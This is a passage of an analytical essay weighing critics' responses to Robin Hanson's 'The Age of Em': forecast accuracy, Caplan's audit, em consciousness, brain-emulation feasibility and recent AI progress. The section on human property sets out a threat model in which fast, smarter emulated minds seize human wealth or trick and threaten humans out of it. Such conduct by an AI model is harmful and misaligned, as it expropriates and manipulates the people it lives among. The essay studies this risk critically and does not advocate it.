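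Watkins dropped those letters because they were inefficient. Alexander thinks Hanson risks the same mistake by assuming that competition would lead ems to adopt the best possible institutions. Hanson's examples include prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. In these markets, people bet on future events so that others can use the odds to make decisions. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) had the impression that Hanson had put his hopes for today's society into his vision of ems.

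Henry Farrell, a political scientist, questioned the assumption that firms come to resemble one another because they discover efficient methods. He wrote in Washington Monthly that politics and people's preference for others like themselves explain the resemblance at least as well. He thinks social science can identify the forces that limit what might happen, but can't make predictions as specific as Hanson's.

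In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that futurists habitually imagine better machines but assume that social arrangements won't improve. He is right that this is odd. But competition is much more likely to spread a practice that one clan can adopt alone, such as a better schedule of breaks, than one that everybody has to adopt together, such as a new alphabet. Prediction markets could be a practice that spreads this way, since a single firm can run one. That makes them more likely to spread than Watkins's spelling reform, though Hanson still has to show that they would earn the firm more money.

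Sandberg warned that each detail added to a description of a single future can make it more convincing but less likely to be true as a whole. For example, if Hanson made twenty independent predictions that were each 90 per cent likely, there would be only a 12 per cent chance that all of them were right. This is no reason to doubt any one of them, but it becomes a problem when many predictions depend on the same assumption, because they can then all fail together.

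Other reviewers objected to particular pieces of evidence. Hanson supports his claim that ems would gather in cities by citing a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum pointed out that although em cities might be large for similar reasons, this doesn't follow from the article. Hanson replied with a better argument, that congestion is one of the main limits on city growth and that ems could mostly avoid it by meeting in virtual reality.

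O'Connor found some of the forecasts old-fashioned, such as the claim that male ems would prefer youthful good looks and female ems would prefer wealth and status. Hanson cited research that found such differences across many cultures. Since ems would inherit their preferences from the humans whose brains were copied, this seems to be one of his safer predictions, at least for early ems.

Richard Jones, a physicist, asked how we can know what foragers valued, since few forager societies survived into historical times and the people who described them had their own biases. Hanson replied in *Age of Em Criticism* that Jones seemed to trust no field but physics to describe unfamiliar conditions, and that he would rather rely on the experts in each field. According to Hanson's blog post *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Jones objected that this was an argument from authority. Anthropologists are the best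 people to ask about foragers, but none has studied how poverty would affect the values of an emulation of a software engineer.

### Five random pages

Hanson asked Caplan to compare him with tenured social scientists given the same task and judged by simple standard theories. At Econlib (2016), Caplan ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts. Caplan expected firms to copy and enslave robot-like people, and thought that if they did, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details were wrong.

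Hanson didn't believe that so much of his book depended on how docile ems were, and he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He commented on 23 passages and concluded on Econlib that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through Caplan's comments and counted again. He left out four passages, two because he thought Caplan had misread them, one because Caplan said he couldn't judge it, and one because he and Caplan disagreed only about the word "participate". By his count, Caplan accepted 7 of the other 19 and rejected 12. Six of the rejections came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like.

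| Method of counting | Passages counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan's own estimate | No count given | 80% |
| Hanson's recount | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Hanson's recount, with the six "robot-like" disputes counted as correct | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| The same recount, with those six left out | 6 of 13 | 46% |

Hanson uses the third method and rounds the result down to 31 per cent. This method is too generous to Hanson because it assumes that Caplan would have accepted all six passages if he had shared Hanson's view of em minds. Four of the seven acceptances are also qualified. Caplan called three of them "very vague, but ok", and he accepted another, about ems leaving humans and their property alone, only on the assumption that ems would be robot-like.

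Caplan also questioned Hanson's claim that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease, asking why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems as germs trouble us. Hanson pointed to operating systems with a core that programmers can prove is secure. Such a proof would help against viruses, but it wouldn't stop a trusted employee from selling a copy of Cora.

The test gives a rough idea of how much depends on docility, but it can't measure the book's accuracy, because there is no em economy to compare it with. Half of Caplan's disagreements came from the docility assumption, which is a lot for a question that Hanson thought mostly unimportant. But the other half had other causes, and Caplan accepted several passages outright or with reservations, so his estimate of 90 per cent was too high even by his own assessments.

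### Does the book take the ems' side?

Caplan took the book's neglect of biological humans as a sign that Hanson was tacitly treating ems as conscious. Hanson also calls ems "your descendants", a phrase that Caplan says almost everyone else would apply to biological humans.

Hanson answered that a book would be unreadable if it kept replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. In his rejoinder at Econlib, Caplan called this explanation "bizarre", because by Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and party politics.

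Whether ems are conscious affects a reader's opinion of the em world but not Hanson's forecasts about wages or cities, since ems who felt nothing would do the same work for the same pay. Someone who has read many pages about em friendships and marriages will probably think of ems as people, although Hanson hasn't argued that they are. Caplan is also right that the human side deserved more space. A year or two may be short compared with em history, but humans living then would care a great deal about how they got through it.

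Caplan had accused Hanson of slipping between forecast and advocacy, and Baum also read the book as "pro-em". Baum quoted a passage about subsidising the technology so that the em era would arrive sooner, and called this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". Hanson replied that he had tried not to take much of a position on the em world's overall value, and that a section near the end of the book neutrally reviews many ways of evaluating it.

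Hanson didn't entirely succeed. In his own summary of the book, he writes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He is predicting what ems would think, but he is also inviting readers to approve. If Hanson wants to subsidise the em era's arrival, he needs to show that it would be better than the likely alternatives, and Baum could fairly complain that the book doesn't do this in any detail.

Poole made almost the opposite accusation. He found the book's tone "strikingly misanthropic" and wondered why Hanson, who has arranged to be frozen when he dies, would want to wake up in such a future. Hanson said he was fine with people disliking the em world if they understood it, but that Poole's dislike seemed to extend to the book's analysis. He added that he doesn't find that world appalling, and would be quite disappointed if seeing it up close changed his mind.

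Ariel Conn's review for the Future of Life Institute, *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), treated the book as a starting point for choosing a future. She noted that much of what Aldous Huxley meant as a warning in *Brave New World* is now commonplace, and that most people would still choose our way of life over that of the 1930s. She thought people might come to accept ems in the same way, but she still asked whether we want this future and whether we could stop it if we didn't.

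### Would humans keep their property?

Hanson offers humans what he calls "a reasonable hope". Humans would own everything the em economy grew from, so they could become its retirees. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten legal and financial systems that everyone relies on. Ems might leave humans alone for the same reason, especially since ems would also retire and want their own savings protected.

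Caplan replied that a small risk would add up quickly, because ems would live through so many generations in one human year. If each em generation has a probability *p* of seizing human property, the probability that it happens within *n* generations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Caplan supposed that *p* was 0.5 per cent and calculated a risk of about 40 per cent per human year. That requires roughly 100 em generations per human year, so at Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, each generation would last only ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 in a human year, and the risk would be 18 per cent. Over an em era of two human years, the risk would be 33 per cent, still far more than most people would accept.

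The 0.5 per cent was only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a risk of 0.05 per cent per generation, the two-year figure drops to about 4 per cent. The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same however long humans have survived. If their safety depended mainly on how firmly the law protected them at the start, surviving the first twenty generations would be evidence that they were likely to survive the next twenty. Caplan expects the risk to rise instead. He argued at Econlib that ems would soon develop a separate identity and social life, and would vastly outnumber a group of humans who held most of the wealth and contributed nothing.

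Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is quite different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. Caplan answered that, by his own argument, humans would likely be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson to explain what was wrong with it. "Likely" overstates a 40 per cent chance, but the challenge was fair. Hanson left the point out when he summed up their disagreement in *Caplan Debate Status*.

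Hanson gave a fuller answer to Baum, who thought that ems so much smarter than humans would surely find ways to trick or threaten them out of their wealth. Hanson replied that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth even though others were much smarter, and that retirees remain rich although they are weaker than the workers around them. This is somewhat reassuring, but human retirees have children among the workers, and workers expect to grow old themselves, while no em expects to become human. The gap in ability between ems and humans would also be far greater. If a human took a weekend to consider an offer, an em at typical speed would have more than five years to plan its next move.

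Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks firms would choose ems too docile to rebel. His argument applies to Hanson's more human-like ems, and it creates a difficulty for anyone who finds Hanson's future attractive. It is easier to believe that ems' lives would be worth living if they resemble us, but humans would then have more reason to fear them.

### Who believed the forecast, and who liked the future?

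Alexander called the book "fascinating, engaging, and probably wrong." Hanson read his review as accepting nearly everything the book says about its main subject, what would happen if cheap ems came next, and as disagreeing only about how likely that was and how valuable the result would be. That overstates Alexander's agreement, because he also expects life in an em economy to be very different from Hanson's forecast, with employers drugging and altering ems until they are "effectively inhuman".

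Peter St Onge, an economist, thought Hanson was too pessimistic about wages. He doubted that the value of human-like work would fall to the very low cost of running an em, however many workers there were. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied to both that taboos against having children didn't stop wages from being very low for most of history. A taboo on copying would be even less effective, since only one em would need to ignore it. St Onge's doubt is more reasonable for the early years, when there might not yet be enough hardware to run all the ems whose work was worth the cost.

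Daniel Levitin reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*. In the extracts quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, he says the future looks grim but he hopes the ems come soon.

| Reviewer | Opinion of the forecast | Opinion of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Accepts copying and subsistence wages, but doubts ems would stay human | Bad, and likely to get worse |
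| Baum | Welcomes the use of social science, but finds parts strained | Dire for humans |
| Poole | Distrusts its confidence | Horrific for everyone |
| St Onge | Mostly plausible, but wages too low | Better than Hanson expects |
| Levitin | Convincing, apart from one doubt about feasibility | Grim-looking, but welcome |
| Caplan | Accepts subsistence wages, but rejects fast growth and most details | Very good for humans if ems are docile |

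Alexander and Baum come closest to accepting Hanson's economics while rejecting his favourable view of the result. Caplan, by contrast, thinks most of the details are wrong but hopes the em era comes. He and Hanson still disagree about what would make it good. Caplan likes the idea of rich humans served by machines that feel nothing, while Hanson's favourable verdict depends on the ems having good lives of their own.

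Farrell doesn't fit into the table, because he enjoyed the book without treating it as a forecast. He thought it widened our sense of what might happen, much as good science fiction does. He preferred Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which the techniques that create emulated minds can also reshape and break them, producing hierarchies of exploitation. He couldn't find a consistent answer in Hanson's book to whether ems would be free or slaves. Hanson sometimes seems to say that ems could detect enslavement and refuse to cooperate, and sometimes that their enslavement would make little difference to his predictions.

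### Would ems come before other AI?

Hanson's forecast assumes that people will copy the brain before they can build a machine that matches it. By Alexander's account, Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas Hanson expected emulation in about a century.

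Alexander accused Hanson of a double standard. Hanson set aside published surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, but for brain scanning he relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists who weren't neuroscientists. He also argued that extra funding would speed up AI research only a little, but the study he cited was about government spending on agricultural research.

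Alexander's broader objection was that inventors rarely succeed by copying biology. Car engines don't imitate muscles, the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and power stations don't digest their fuel. When he wrote, researchers still couldn't convincingly simulate the behaviour of a nematode worm, which has only about 300 neurons. A $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a notorious failure. Levitin's one doubt was similar. He asked why nobody had emulated an ant's brain if we were anywhere near emulating human ones.

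Jones thought the difficulty might be fundamental. Engineers design a computer so that its software can ignore most of the physics of its chips, which is why one machine can emulate another. Brains evolved without any need to separate information processing from chemistry in this way. Jones concluded that an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how the brain develops and changes. Hanson replied that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains. Sandberg, who has worked on emulation, believes there are fairly strong arguments that it is feasible, but thinks Hanson spent too little effort on them. In his *Book Review*, McCluskey was least sure of the assumptions about human-level intelligence being hard to understand.

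A working emulation would also have to be cheap. One reader of Alexander's review guessed that by 2066 a $100 million supercomputer might run one em on 10 megawatts of power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost nearly $9 million a year, so hardly anyone would be worth emulating. Alexander expected the price to fall to about fifty dollars within another two decades. Other readers doubted this, because shrinking transistors no longer saved as much power as it once had.

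Emulation research has made progress since then, though nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Other researchers used the map to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many. A map of connections also leaves out much of what an em would need, such as how each cell responds to signals and how its connections change with learning.

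Other kinds of AI have advanced much faster. By late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. An estimate of several centuries to human-level AI now looks badly wrong, and Alexander's objection looks right. So does the doubt Mark Bahner expressed in a 2016 comment at Econlib, where he asked whether anybody really thought we would run self-driving cars on an em of the world's best taxi driver.

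Hanson's enlarged edition came out before most of this progress. The book assumed that ems would come first, but when he now writes about cultural drift, he mentions ems and broadly human-level AI as alternatives.

Sandberg argued in 2016 that the basic economics would hold for AI as well as ems, because both turn capital almost directly into labour. If anything, AI strengthens the argument about wages. Cora won't agree to be copied unless she gets $2 on top of the cost of her hardware, but an AI system that wants nothing for itself can work for the cost of the hardware alone. Hanson's predictions about clans, marriage and religion don't carry over to AI, because they depend on workers having human minds. Neither does his main reason for thinking that the workers would be glad to exist. AI might eventually help scientists to emulate a brain, but the first ems would then enter an economy where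 machines already did most of the work.
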